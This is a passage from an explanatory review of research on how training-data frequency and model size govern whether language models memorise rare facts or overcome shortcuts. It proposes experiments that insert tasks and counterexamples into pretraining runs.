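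A 70-million-parameter model trained on text that included 320,000 biographies learned almost none of their facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With four times as many biographies, a 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share was fixed and model size varied, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to above 60%. Smaller shares required larger models before accuracy rose.

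Even after much longer training at a share of 20%, both models still had an accuracy near zero. The 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the 410-million-parameter model about 200 times. Training for longer still might change this, but the result matches what the utility rule predicts when something ranks too low to fit.

Gu and colleagues independently reached much the same explanation for the thresholds as Huang and colleagues. A model with limited capacity does best to use it where it lowers the loss most, so almost none goes to the biographies until using it there would lower the loss more than using it on web text. The theory predicts that the critical share follows a power law in model size, and their experiments matched this prediction, including a test with real facts from Wikipedia.

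One of their remedies was to discard some biographies at random. The biographies' share of the mixture stayed the same, so each remaining fact appeared more often, and the models memorised many more facts in total. This wouldn't carry over directly to counterexamples, because each biography is a separate thing to learn, whereas a thousand different photographs of waterbirds on land all support one rule. Discarding some photographs and repeating the rest would leave the frequency of the rule unchanged and make each remaining photograph easier to memorise.

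The experiment also shows the risk of testing a data mixture on small models. A researcher who trained a 70-million-parameter model with biographies as 20% of the mixture would conclude that the biographies are useless, although a larger model might learn most of them.

### From rare tasks to counterexamples

Neither study tested whether these results apply to shortcuts. The tasks they inserted were rare, but nothing else in the training text taught a competing answer to an input such as "address analyze". A counterexample to a shortcut, however, appears alongside many examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer.

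The utility rule might extend to this case. If a network already uses the background to classify birds, learning the shape of the bill mostly helps on counterexamples, the images where the background misleads. The added value of the intended rule, using bill shape, is then roughly the frequency of counterexamples times the loss it saves on each. If so, a larger model should need fewer counterexamples to learn the rule, and adding counterexamples should have the same effect on a small model as making it larger.

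The proof may not apply to shortcuts, because it assumes that tasks use separate directions, whereas a shortcut and the intended rule compete to predict the same label from the same input. The theory also does not account for the possibility that a large model simply memorises the counterexamples, as the image models of Sagawa and colleagues did.

Sreekumar and Boddeti tested the competition directly, on a much smaller scale, in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*. They generated data from two yes-or-no variables, A and B, and trained small networks of different widths and depths to predict A. In most of the data, B depended on A, so the features that reveal B worked as a shortcut. In the rest, B was independent of A, which broke the shortcut. If B is equally likely to be yes or no, the shortcut is still right by chance in about half of those examples, so only the other half are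 counterexamples. The researchers varied the share of shortcut-breaking data and measured the relative drop in accuracy when the shortcut stopped working.

| True rule for A | Effect of more shortcut-breaking data | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: a straight line separates the classes | Hardly needed, since 1% was enough | Little room for any |
| Difficult: a complicated boundary, but an exact one | Less reliance at every size | Less reliance |
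| Impossible: the classes overlap | Less reliance | More reliance, especially when such data were scarce |

In the second row, both size and counterexamples reduce reliance, as the extended utility rule would predict. The third row contradicts that prediction. When the intended rule can't classify every training example correctly, a larger network gains more from the shortcut, which did fit the training data. The noisy real cue in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues had a similar effect. Whether counterexample frequency can substitute for model size may therefore depend on whether the intended rule is exact, like the odd-or-even sum that Chou and Hoang used, or leaves some examples unexplained.

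These were tiny networks trained on two-dimensional data. In the runs for the lower two rows, shortcut-breaking examples and ordinary ones never appeared in the same batch. Pretraining mixes them within batches, and the spacing experiment suggests that this difference could matter.

### Testing a shortcut by insertion

A direct test would add a shortcut to an inserted task. For instance, each example in the comparison task could begin with a marker that agrees with the answer most of the time. The researcher could then control both how often the task appears and what share of its examples are counterexamples.

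| Task examples per batch | Share that are counterexamples | Counterexamples in 50,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 5,000 |

The top two rows have the same number of counterexamples but shortcuts that differ in strength. The top and bottom rows have equally strong shortcuts but differ tenfold in the number of counterexamples. Training every model size on all three mixtures would show whether the number or the share of counterexamples matters more, and whether that depends on model size. The test set should contain new pairs in which the marker is right, wrong or missing. A task with many more than 10,000 possible pairs would be better, because 50,000 counterexamples drawn from a small pool would repeat often enough for large models to memorise them.

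The amount of compute required is a problem. Training the five OLMo sizes once on 210 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, so training them on three mixtures would take 2.4 × 10²² operations, and ten mixtures would take 8 × 10²².

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute needed for such studies by putting ten unrelated experiments into one pretraining run. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the tokens. The experiments included invented facts, leaked benchmark answers and hidden trigger phrases. Five repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings. The changes hardly affected the model otherwise. On 10,000 benchmark questions that had not leaked, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the changes.

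They then trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same modified data. The insertions generally had a larger effect on larger models. For example, inserted mathematics problems produced some reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters. This resembles the pattern that Huang and colleagues found, but most insertions were made at a single fixed rate, so the results don't show whether a higher rate would have made up for a model's smaller size.

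Sharing a run is valid only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk check this before pretraining by briefly training a partly trained model on a mixture in which about 1% of the data comes from one experiment, then measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and found no significant effects among their ten. To check that the test can detect dependence, they also ran it on standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points.

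Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour. A shortcut study would do this if it put the same task into one run at several frequencies. Giving each frequency its own set of 100 tokens would keep a model from reusing the hidden values, but the model might still reuse the general method of comparing them. The utility rule also suggests that inserted tasks compete for capacity, most strongly in the smallest model, where one insertion could crowd out another. That would look like an effect of size on shortcut reliance. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran their check on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a study that compares sizes should repeat it on its smallest model.

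One of their experiments suggests a design that needs fewer training runs. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured how well the model had learned a set of invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared, to keep the result close to a target. A researcher could do the same with counterexamples, raising or lowering their frequency until reliance on the shortcut reaches a chosen level, such as 10 points. Comparing the frequency needed at each model size would then show how much a change in size offsets a change in counterexample frequency, with one run per size instead of one for every combination of size and frequency.
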